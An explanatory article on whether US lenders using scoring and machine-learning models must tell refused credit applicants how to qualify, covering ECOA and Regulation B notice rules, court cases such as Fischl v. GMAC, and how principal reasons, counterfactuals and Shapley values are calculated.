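# Explanations of automated lending decisions: must lenders tell refused applicants how to qualify?

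## What can a refused applicant be told?

Automated lending is the use of statistical models to decide who gets credit, how much and at what price. A model uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay, and the lender approves or refuses the application largely on that estimate. Retailers and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers did so, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

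In many places, applicants refused by an automated lending system have a legal right to some explanation. In the United States, for instance, the lender must give its main reasons. But an explanation can cover either what counted against the applicant or what would lead to approval, and these can be quite different.

### From application to decision

The traditional scoring model is a points table. Its builder collects records of good and bad past loans and works out statistically which facts about the borrowers best predicted the outcome. These facts, such as the share of a card limit in use or the age of the borrower's oldest account, are called features. The builder divides each feature into ranges and gives each range points. In the Federal Reserve Board's illustration, the ranges for card use are above 90 percent of the limit, between 50 and 90 percent, and below 50 percent. The applicant's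 score is the sum of the points. A typical model has only eight to fifteen features, partly because credit features tend to be correlated, so adding more improves the predictions little.

When a loan officer checks an applicant against fixed requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, failing one can be enough for a refusal. A scoring system adds up points for different features, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. A low score therefore seldom has a single cause, and a better result on any feature with room to improve might have raised the total enough to qualify.

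The lender then picks a cut-off score. Banks base it on how much risk they are willing to take, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) from the FDIC, which insures and supervises US banks. The same person can therefore pass at one lender and fail at another. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), drafted by the US nonprofit FinRegLab with a group of large banks, gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. Lenders may also apply rules outside the score, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, so a person can clear the cut-off and still not get the loan.

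### An applicant with 180 points

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on four features and approves anyone with 200 points or more. An applicant with few recent credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see a credit record, usually after an application) earns more points than one with many.

| Feature | Applicant | Typical applicant at the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 50 | −35 |
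| Card utilisation | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Income | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | −20 |

The largest shortfalls are credit history, at 35 points, and inquiries, at 10. If the lender chooses its reasons by this comparison, which is one accepted method, and states the top two, both will be accurate but of little use to the applicant this month. A credit history lengthens only with time, and raising the inquiries score to the typical 40 points would bring the total to only 190, which is still a refusal.

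Suppose the applicant uses savings to pay down the cards. Their utilisation score rises from 45 points to 70 and their total to 205, which is enough for approval. This is the only quick way to qualify, but the notice omits utilisation because it was only 5 points below the typical figure and ranked third. A longer notice would have listed it last, without showing that it was the item worth spending money on.

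The ranking correctly measures how far the applicant lags behind other people on each feature, but approval depends on how many points the applicant can still gain. The applicant may be able to gain many points even on a feature where they are nearly average.

### When a machine-learning model replaces the table

A growing number of banks now use machine-learning models for these decisions. The models usually learn from a set of past loans and then stay fixed until the bank releases a new version. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) describes a popular one, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the trees before it. FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting.

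In such a model, a feature no longer has a fixed number of points. A missed payment on a card the borrower hardly uses may count for much less than one on a card in regular use. Risk may rise slowly with debt up to some level and steeply above it. It can even fall and then rise as utilisation increases, so that people with moderate utilisation look safer than both those who almost never borrow and those near their limits.

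Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained an XGBoost model on public loan data and found a refused applicant who was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would approve this person at 66 percent, refuse them at 55, and approve them again below about 50. "Pay down your cards" is safe advice under the invented points table, but this applicant could pay down enough to qualify, keep paying, and be refused again.

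No one can read the reasons off a table either. Some lenders restrict the model so that people can follow it. Others run a separate method afterwards to estimate how much each feature contributed, which is called a post-hoc explanation. That estimate may be inaccurate, and there is more than one way to test it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use US refusal notices as their case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One common test checks whether the named features alone are enough to support the model's output. Another measures how far the output drops without them. The two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

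### Reasons, counterfactuals, recourse and contestation

The applicant with 180 points could receive any of four things. People call most of them "explanations", which causes a good deal of confusion.

| What the applicant receives | What it might look like here | What it is mainly good for |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | "Length of credit history; number of recent inquiries" | Understanding the refusal, spotting errors |
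| Counterfactual explanation | "With lower card utilisation, worth 70 points instead of 45, we would have approved you" | Understanding what the decision turned on, sometimes exposing discrimination |
| Recourse advice | "Pay your card balances down by this amount, then apply again" | Qualifying later |
| Means to contest | The data behind the score, its source, and a way to demand a review | Challenging the refusal |

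Principal reasons are the factors that counted most against the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that comparing an applicant with average borrowers identifies extreme deficiencies rather than near-misses. They see a good argument for this approach, because reasons serve as a justification, and a refused applicant deserves to know what dominated the decision, whether or not they can do anything about it. This is a fair defence of the two-reason notice, since a short credit history was the main mark against the applicant and a letter about card balances alone would have hidden that.

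Reasons also help people catch mistakes, and they discourage discrimination because the lender has to commit to a basis for its decision. FinRegLab lists both purposes, along with teaching applicants how their finances affect their access to credit. Wording that suits one purpose can undermine another. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who never missed a mortgage payment dispute the record. But someone who did miss payments may conclude that they should pay the mortgage before other debts, when serious arrears on those debts would probably have hurt their score about as much. Applicants can't act on some reasons, such as a past bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for years. The framework therefore uses the term "useability" rather than "actionability", which might suggest that every reason has a remedy.

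A counterfactual explanation states a change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and is told that the lender would have offered the loan at £45,000. The paper's definition holds every other variable constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes the data as little as possible. The explanation describes only how the decision depends on the data, so the lender need not disclose the model's inner workings, and nobody needs to know what causes what in the applicant's life.

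*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from rankings of features, which explain a score. In the invented case, the ranking accounts for a gap of 20 points, and the counterfactual identifies a change that would have led to approval. There is usually more than one such change. Twenty more points for credit history would also have been enough, so "with a longer credit history, we would have approved you" is a true counterfactual, but it won't help the applicant for some years.

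Recourse is the applicant's ability to get a different decision through actions open to them, and recourse advice tells them which actions to take. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, proposed adding a "flipset" to refusal notices, a list of exact changes that would reverse the decision. In their example, the applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. They state that such changes are not the principal reasons for the refusal. Advice can also involve changing the loan instead of the borrower's finances. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) includes an offer to approve a loan if the borrower extends the term from 10 to 20 years.

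A counterfactual tells applicants what to change but not how to change it, so Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against treating every counterfactual about a changeable feature as advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person who raises their income by changing jobs, which also resets their length of employment and may cancel the gain. The same could happen to the applicant with 180 points. Paying down the cards from savings would raise the score to 205, five points more than needed. If the applicant instead takes out a new loan to clear the cards, the loan application adds an inquiry, and losing more than five points for it would lead to another refusal.

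Applicants also differ in what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes advice to raise income by 10 percent and ask for 3 percent less money, which some applicants could follow and others could not. It also notes that a person may be able to make either of two changes but not both.

Some refused applicants cannot qualify whatever they change. Cheon and colleagues tested this on public home-equity loan data with a logistic regression, the standard statistical method behind points tables. They used SHAP, a common method for dividing a model's output among its features, to name four features for each refused applicant. In 77 percent of cases, changing any one of the four alone would not have reversed the decision. This figure overstates SHAP's failures, because many of these applicants had no such feature to name. About 22 percent of refused applicants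 could not reach approval by any change, and another 37 percent could do so only by changing several features together. The remaining 41 percent could have qualified by changing a single feature, but for a little under half of them, the four named features did not include one that would have worked.

The shares varied considerably on two other datasets, and the data were simplified, so these figures are not estimates for real lenders. Still, the invented applicant's problem does not seem to be an arithmetic fluke.

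Everything so far assumes that the refusal was correct, but an applicant who contests a refusal does not accept that assumption. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) builds its account on this difference. Suppose a credit bureau had lost the applicant's oldest account, and the true history would have earned the applicant 50 points. The correct total would be 215. Following the advice to pay down the cards would still lead to approval, but the applicant would be spending savings to make up for someone else's error.

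Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that a refused applicant could use and that should persuade a lender by its own standards: wrong data about the applicant, neglected facts that would overturn the decision, and conflicting predictions from models with equally good support. They think counterfactuals are weak evidence. If a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan, the lender may be making a mistake near the cut-off, but the mistake could be approving that applicant rather than refusing this one.

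Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about cases of discrimination. If changing only the applicant's race would have turned a refusal into an approval, the applicant has grounds to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason. But the features useful for a challenge tend to be ones the applicant cannot change, while recourse requires ones they can, so a single counterfactual will not serve both purposes. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one later. Supplying several might still achieve this, though a lender choosing among true counterfactuals has little reason to pick the one that invites a complaint. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also raises doubt about whether an explanation that helps someone decide to contest a decision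 is enough for the review that follows.

If the data are right and the lender has not discriminated, the applicant with 180 points has little to contest. It would help the applicant to know what change in card balances would lead to approval, which the lender could work out from its own table. Does any law require the lender to disclose this, and should the law require it?

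## Does US credit law require advice on how to qualify?

The main US law on refusal notices is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and gave refused applicants a right to the lender's reasons. The notice provisions do not mention advice on how to qualify. The argument that lenders owe applicants this advice therefore has to rest on what Congress wanted the notices to achieve, and a 1983 appeals court decision gives it some support.

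### Who gets a notice, and when

The Act gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision (U.S. Code, 2021). Every applicant who suffers adverse action has a right to a statement containing "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant asked for.

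The details are in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) is a near copy of rules that the Federal Reserve Board wrote. The deadlines are in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

| What happened | When the lender must notify the applicant |
|---|---|
| The lender received a completed application | Within 30 days of receiving it |
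| The lender took adverse action on an incomplete application | Within 30 days, unless it sends a notice of incompleteness instead |
| The lender took adverse action on an existing account | Within 30 days |
| The lender offered different terms and the applicant did not take them | Within 90 days of telling the applicant about the offer |

The eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines "applicant" to include anyone who has already received credit, so a lender that closes one customer's account may owe that customer a notice. However, a district court ruled that an existing borrower who was not asking for new credit was not an applicant. Four federal agencies urged the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB, FTC, DOJ, Federal Reserve Board file joint amicus brief* (2021). The regulation's notice requirement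 excludes some unfavorable changes, such as action over a default on the account or new terms for substantially all accounts of the same class.

A lender can lawfully leave its reasons out of the refusal letter if the letter tells applicants that they may ask for them. Applicants have 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can meet these requirements orally. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

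### What counts as a specific, principal reason

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the adverse action. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or policies, or tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. Telling the applicant with 180 points "You scored below our minimum" would be true, but it would not be a lawful statement of reasons.

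Most of the practical rules are in the regulation's official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. In the commentary's example, a lender that refuses an applicant because of "age of automobile" must give that reason, even if the applicant cannot see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan.

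The reasons a lender must give depend on where the application failed. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a middle band and the officer refuses the application after a closer look, the reasons must come from both stages. Under the commentary, lenders can choose among several methods for ranking scored factors. The commentary has no exemption for complicated models, and in 2022 the CFPB told lenders not to use algorithms that leave them unable to give accurate reasons (*CFPB to lenders*, ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

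The commentary also does not fix a number of reasons, but it states that giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". This is guidance about usefulness, not a cap, so a lender with five principal reasons would presumably have to give all five. A short list always leaves out information, though. Barocas and colleagues observe that principal reasons and counterfactuals both highlight some features and withhold the rest.

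Under the commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The omission hardly matters here, because applicants would assume that their residence was too short. It matters more with a machine-learning model like the one in the previous section, under which a person refused at 55 percent card utilisation could qualify either by borrowing more or by paying down their cards. A notice that gave only "card utilisation" as the reason would not tell them that either change would work.

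If a lender doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low, it is hard to see how the same rules could require it to say how much the factor would have to change. The commentary is therefore strong evidence against a duty to advise.

### The credit report disclosures

An applicant refused because of a credit report also gets disclosures under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The bank examiner Ammermann (2013) points out in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* that the two laws serve different purposes. The FCRA notice directs applicants to the files that credit bureaus hold on them, so that they can check for errors.

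The U.S. Code (2022) requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used in the decision, along with related information such as the key factors that lowered the score. The lender must also identify the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. It must tell applicants of their right to get a copy of their report and to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information with the bureau.

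The key factors resemble principal reasons, and the lender must list up to four of them, or five if one is the number of inquiries. But according to the CFPB commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Key factors explain a credit score, whereas ECOA requires the reasons for this lender's decision, and the two can differ. A lender might refuse someone with an excellent score because their income is too low for the loan. It also isn't enough for the lender to say that it used a credit report. If it refused because the report showed unpaid debts, it must give the unpaid debts as the reason.

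If the lender had also used a credit score from a bureau, the applicant with 180 points might learn from this second list that card balances had lowered that score. Card utilisation could be a key factor in the bureau's score even though it was not a principal reason for the refusal. The applicant still would not know that the lender's cut-off was 200, or that paying down the cards would add 25 points to the lender's total.

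The two notices work best together. While President Ford was considering the 1976 bill, a lawyer at the federal Office of Consumer Affairs wrote a memo supporting it (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, 1976). He argued that people who knew why a lender had refused them would benefit more from their right to see their credit file, because they could better judge whether it was accurate. This would help applicants contest errors, but it would not help an applicant whose file is correct.

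### Where the rules come closest to instructions

Regulation B does provide for a notice that tells applicants what to do next. If an application lacks information that the applicant could supply, the lender can send a notice of incompleteness, which must specify what is missing, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will not consider the application further if the applicant does not respond. The CFPB provides a sample form.

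A notice of incompleteness does give the applicant an instruction, but it only asks for information about their finances, not a change in them. Applicants who complete the file get a decision, which may well be a refusal. Lenders can often skip the notice, too. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender without enough data for a decision can instead deny the application and give incompleteness as the reason. If the lender already has enough data, it must judge the application and give its actual reasons.

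A counteroffer is more useful to someone who wants a loan. The lender declines the application but names an amount or terms it would accept. The House committee's report on the 1976 bill gives the example of a borrower who asks for $800 when the lender thinks the borrower's finances justify only $500. An offer of $500 is in effect a counterfactual, because it shows that the lender would have agreed to a request for that amount. It is better than most counterfactuals because the borrower can accept it and get the money without changing their finances and applying again.

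No lender has to make a counteroffer, and one that does need not keep it open for any particular time. If the applicant accepts a smaller loan, the regulation does not treat the outcome as adverse action, so the applicant has no right to learn why the lender refused the larger one. If the applicant does not accept, the lender must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Many lenders may prefer the sample form that combines the counteroffer with the refusal notice, since they then have nothing further to send.

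Lenders can also give guidance before anyone applies. The commentary describes a lender that reviews a consumer's information and tells them the loan amount, rate and terms they could qualify for under various programmes. The lender can treat this conversation as an inquiry, which requires no notice. But if it evaluates the information and tells the consumer it would not approve a loan, it has denied an application and must send a notice. Regulation B thus allows lenders to explain what a person could get, but imposes a duty only when they refuse, and that duty is to give reasons rather than advice on how to qualify.

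### What Congress wanted applicants to learn

The best evidence for a broader duty is in the Senate committee's report on the 1976 amendments. Few lenders then told applicants more than that they had been refused. The committee thought a duty to give reasons was a "strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to make it on improper grounds. It also saw "a broader need" for refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", which it thought would have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Finally, it expected that applicants would be able to correct any mistake the lender had relied on. Selbst (2023) lists the same three purposes in a presentation on existing law.

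The Senate committee's examples of useful reasons were short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overextended finances. All three include the direction of the problem. The commentary requires less, since it lets a lender write only "length of residence". It also says that lenders need not describe "how or why" a factor hurt an applicant, which fits awkwardly with the committee's expectation that applicants would learn "how" their credit is deficient. A court that took the Senate report seriously could reasonably think that the commentary requires too little.

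According to the same report, the committee thought a short checklist would be enough, rather than a long personal letter, provided it reasonably indicated the grounds for the refusal. That remark concerned a version of the bill that asked for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies. The Act as passed requires "specific reasons", which seems somewhat more demanding. The committee had also heard lenders object to the cost of giving everyone written reasons, and it decided that lenders should have to give them only to applicants who asked.

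The report reprints some letters that witnesses had submitted, warning that they were "not necessarily ideal". One comes close to recourse advice. In it, the lender refuses the application over length of residence, says that such applicants may qualify later "after achieving additional residence and employment stability", and invites the applicant to try again, but does not state how many years would be enough. In another, the lender refuses over low income and asks whether it missed any other income. The committee evidently liked the idea of refused applicants returning with better applications, and noted that lenders could gain profitable loans this way. However, it did not propose requiring lenders to explain how an applicant could improve an application.

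The educational benefit the committee described was partly a benefit to the public. The committee expected that people would learn over time what lenders look for, and that the credit market would become more competitive. Millions of short notices could achieve some of this even if few recipients learned exactly what would get them approved.

### A refused BMW loan and the limits of vagueness

In September 1980, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender, General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), refused him in a form letter that gave the reason "credit references are insufficient". In fact, its credit supervisor thought that his credit history was too short and too thin, and that it showed no sustained monthly payments as large as those for the car. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC did not count mortgage payments. His credit report also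 listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and recorded a good account with the retailer Sears as only an inquiry. GMAC marked the part of the letter about outside sources "disclosure inapplicable", although it had used the report.

The trial court ruled for GMAC, partly because its wording resembled an item on the Federal Reserve Board's sample checklist. The appeals court reversed in the Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). It began with a rather fine distinction. The Board's phrase was "insufficient credit references", which suggests too few references, whereas GMAC's wording suggested that something was wrong with them. The court then held that the notice would have failed even if the two phrases meant the same. Several factors had led to the refusal, and a GMAC employee had admitted at trial that "many things" could come under the description.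 The reason was misleading, or at best too vague. (The sample form in Selbst's presentation now has "Insufficient number of credit references", which at least settles whether quantity or quality was the problem.)

Parts of the opinion sound like an argument for recourse advice. The judges quoted a commentator's complaint that the stated reason "fails to tell them how they can meet the creditor's requirements". They added that Fischl did not know the lender's minimum standards and was "unable to translate this reason into concrete criteria", so he could not improve his application, correct errors or guard against discrimination. If a notice has to give applicants concrete criteria, a lender might have to disclose something like "we require three years of credit history", which is close to a counterfactual.

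These sentences are not a sound basis for a general duty. Fischl complained that GMAC had concealed its actual grounds, which were his brief credit history and the size of the loan relative to his existing obligations. A letter stating those two reasons would have given him what he said the law required. The court also quoted the Board's new interpretation, in force for less than three months, under which lenders "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against someone. It called the interpretation rational and suggested no exception to the quoted sentence, which is still in the commentary more than forty years later.

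The Justice Department had taken a similar position in 1979, when it obtained a consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from using phrases like "insufficient credit references" without stating how the references were insufficient. This was a settlement, so no court had to decide the point, but it is consistent with the result in Fischl's case. Both required the lender to identify the deficiency, but neither required it to tell the applicant how to correct it.

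Fischl also won on the FCRA. The trial court had reasoned that the credit report contained nothing negative and that the problem was what it lacked. The appeals court held that a refusal based on the report triggers the disclosure duty even if its contents are favourable. This matters to people with short credit histories, whose files may contain nothing negative but too little information.

### Can a purpose create a duty?

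Courts do use the Act's purposes to interpret it. The clearest example is the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004). A car dealer bought Tonja Treadway's name from a list of people who had recently filed for bankruptcy, then wrote to tell her that she was "pre-approved". The dealer checked her credit report, decided that no lender would accept her and did not send her application to any. According to Treadway, the dealer told her that a bank would finance a new car, but not a used one, if she found a cosigner. Her godmother signed the papers, which turned out to make her the buyer rather than a cosigner.

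The dealer argued that it could not deny credit because it did not lend. The judges held that withholding the application was a denial, so the dealer owed Treadway a notice. They quoted the Senate report on education and error correction but discussed discrimination at greater length. They wrote that without a duty to notify, dealers could discard the credit reports of all minority applicants "and none would be the wiser".

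The dealer told Treadway to choose a new car and bring a cosigner, which had the form of advice on how to qualify. She got this instead of a refusal notice, and it hid the fact that anyone had turned her down. Her case is a good reason to require a notice whether or not the lender also gives advice. It supports a duty to advise much less, because the court used the purposes of the notice requirement to decide who must send a notice and did not add to what the notice must contain.

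Courts can also use the Act's purposes to read it narrowly. The law firm Severson & Werson quotes a later ruling involving Capital One, in which the court cited the same two purposes but doubted that the bank's conduct was the kind of adverse decision the Act covers.

An argument for a broad duty succeeded in a more recent case, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Townstone Financial, Inc* (2024). The Seventh Circuit opened with the Act's aim of equal access to credit and held, on the basis of the Act's text, that it covers lenders that discourage people from applying, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. Regulation B already banned discouraging "prospective applicants", so the CFPB was defending a written rule. Someone who sued for recourse advice would have no such rule to rely on and would have to overcome a written statement that lenders need not do nearly that much.

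The wording of the Act is a further obstacle to requiring such advice. Applicants have a right to the reasons for "the adverse action taken", which is a past decision, while recourse advice concerns an application the lender has not yet received. The Fifth Circuit stayed within the ordinary meaning of "specific" when it read the word to require a precise reason, but the ordinary meaning of "reasons" does not include a plan for qualifying. In the invented case, for example, reducing card use would be the quickest route to approval, even though high card use was not the main reason for the refusal.

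The statute also gives lenders a defence. The House committee's report, in the same Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, describes a provision that protects a lender from liability for anything it did in good faith and in conformity with an official regulation or interpretation, even if a court later finds that interpretation invalid. GMAC could not use this defence because its checklist phrase did not match its reasons. But a lender that accurately named the factors it scored, and relied on the commentary in not explaining how they counted, would have a strong claim to it. Even a court that disagreed with the commentary would therefore struggle to hold lenders liable for having given no advice in the past.

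The educational purpose is still a good argument against reasons so general that applicants cannot tell what the lender objected to, and a fair argument for requiring lenders to state the direction of the problem. It is also a reason for the CFPB or Congress to ask for more. But laws often fall short of their purposes, as ECOA also does with discrimination. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) describe refusal notices as "outcome-based explanations", which identify the facts relevant to a decision without describing the rules behind it. They argue that a lender with a machine-learning model could use explanation techniques to comply with existing law and still leave people unable to judge whether the basis for its decisions is defensible. They propose seeking explanations of how the lender developed the model. They do not suggest that existing law already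 requires notices to include this information, and it would be odd to treat the educational purpose differently.

### What the applicant with 180 points can demand

Federal credit law does not require the lender to tell this applicant to pay down their cards. The lender must send a written refusal within 30 days of the completed application and either include its reasons or explain how to get them. Stating the reasons as "Length of credit history; number of recent inquiries" would probably be enough. The lender scored both factors, and they had the largest shortfalls under an accepted method. They are also much clearer than "credit references are insufficient". The lender need not add that the history was too short, that the cut-off was 200 or that the applicant missed it by 20 points.

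If the lender did count utilisation as a principal reason, it could write just "card utilisation". The applicant might guess correctly that lower balances would help, but would not know whether to pay off $200 or $2,000. The application was complete, so the lender has no reason to send a notice of incompleteness. It could offer a smaller loan if its cut-off for those is lower, but it does not have to.

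The lender could not send the advice alone, either. "Pay down your cards and apply again" would break the rule because it leaves out the principal reasons, which were the credit history and the inquiries, even though it is the most useful thing the lender could write. Nothing in the notice rules prevents the lender from giving both the reasons and the advice. The applicant can also call and ask. Fischl got more specific reasons from GMAC by phone, though the court held that the call did not make up for the defective letter.

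## How are reasons and counterfactuals calculated, and when do they disagree?

A lender needs two separate calculations to give the applicant with 180 points both its reasons and some advice. It finds the reasons by comparing the applicant with other people, and the advice by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Each calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic with a points table, but with a machine-learning model the lender also has to make several technical choices, some of which change what it tells the applicant.

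### Two averages, two sets of reasons

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B describes two methods for choosing principal reasons from a scoring system. Under the cut-off method, the lender takes the applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the passing score and averages their points on each factor. The principal reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The all-applicant method is the same, except that the averages cover everyone who applied. A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one, but the commentary does not define that phrase.

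The earlier table for the applicant with 180 points used the cut-off method. Suppose the average points across all of this lender's applicants are 25 for credit history, 60 for utilisation, 35 for inquiries and 55 for income.

| Feature | Applicant | Average at the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
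| Card utilisation | 45 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Income | 90 | 60 | −30 | 55 | −35 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 20 | 175 | −5 |

Comparing this applicant with the average for all applicants, rather than for those at the cut-off of 200, changes the leading reason from credit history to card utilisation. A two-reason notice would then read "card utilisation; length of credit history". Short histories are common among this lender's applicants, so 15 points for credit history is only a little below average, but people at the cut-off usually have long histories. They also use their cards more heavily than applicants in general, and their long histories make up for it.

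The all-applicant notice happens to be more useful here because it lists the cards first. But the average applicant scores 175 in total and would also be refused. Someone who raised their utilisation score to the average of 60 would reach 195 and still not qualify. The cut-off averages, by contrast, describe a person who gets the loan. If a factor's shortfall under that method is as large as the applicant's whole gap, closing it is enough for approval, so the leading reason can also be a true counterfactual. A typical credit history would bring this applicant to 215, although that would take years.

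Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the passing standard, because a notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. They add that the law's educational purpose supports this, since applicants need to learn where they fell short of qualifying. This seems right as a general rule, even though the invented applicant would do better under the other method.

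### Dividing up a score with Shapley values

A machine-learning model has no fixed points to subtract, so lenders often use Shapley values instead. These come from a 1953 paper in game theory on how to divide the gains from a joint effort fairly among the players. Here the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. SHAP, mentioned earlier, is the best-known version.

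The calculation starts from the baseline. The lender switches one feature at a time to the applicant's value, in some order, and records how far the score moves at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order, of which there are 24 with four features, and averages the movements for each feature. As a formula, the contribution of feature k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

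where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out k. The value v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others remain at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. The contributions always add up to the full difference between the applicant and the baseline.

In a points table, the order in which values are switched makes no difference. If the baseline is the average of all applicants, switching credit history to the applicant's value lowers the score by 10 points whether or not utilisation has already been switched. The Shapley values are therefore −10 for history, −15 for utilisation, −5 for inquiries and +35 for income, which are the shortfalls from the all-applicant method with the signs reversed.

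This match requires an additive model, in which the points for one feature never depend on another. It also requires independent features if the lender fills in the missing ones by averaging over people who resemble the applicant on the known ones, as the original version of SHAP does. For example, if people with short histories also tend to use their cards heavily, a short history already lowers the utilisation points the lender expects, so the calculation attributes part of the utilisation shortfall to history.

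A lender can avoid this by drawing the missing features from all applicants, regardless of the known features, and additivity is then enough for the match. But the mixture may describe a person who could not exist, such as someone with a $5,000 balance, a $10,000 limit and 90 percent utilisation. One remedy is to switch such linked features as a group.

### Why the baseline matters more in complex models

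With an additive model, changing the baseline shifts a given feature's contribution by the same amount for every applicant. In the table, credit history always counts for 25 points less under the all-applicant method than under the cut-off method. If features interact, the shift depends on the rest of the applicant's record, so the lender can't work out the effect of its choice of baseline from a few averages.

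Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. They trained a model made of boosted decision trees, refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants, and explained 400 of the refusals in each of five runs. Each explanation compared the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Switching from a general sample of such people to the 50 whose records the model handled most like the applicant's changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants.

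The simulation used a known formula for default risk. Replacing the fitted model with that formula, while keeping the same comparison groups, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason considerably more than errors in the model did.

In one extreme case from the simulation, the applicant was using 53 percent of their card limit and had an account at least 90 days overdue. The general group of people who had just passed also used 53 percent on average, but only about half had any missed payments, so missed payments accounted for more than the entire gap. In the closely matched group, who had also just passed, everyone had missed payments but average card use was 27 percent, so card debt became the leading reason. The commentary's wording fits the general group better, but a lender could reasonably argue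 that the matched group is the fairer comparison.

In the general comparison, the second-largest factor against this applicant was the age of their credit file, although their oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed younger files to be less risky at high card use, so this result is not evidence about real borrowers. But a model could learn a similar pattern from data. If the lender then gave only "length of credit history" as the reason, the applicant would be left to assume theirs was too short.

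When two features interact, an explanation must also divide their joint effect between them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) works through the simplest case, a model with two features. It measures the effect of changing the first feature twice, once with the second at the applicant's value and once with it at the baseline, and averages the results. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed the method specifically for refusal notices.

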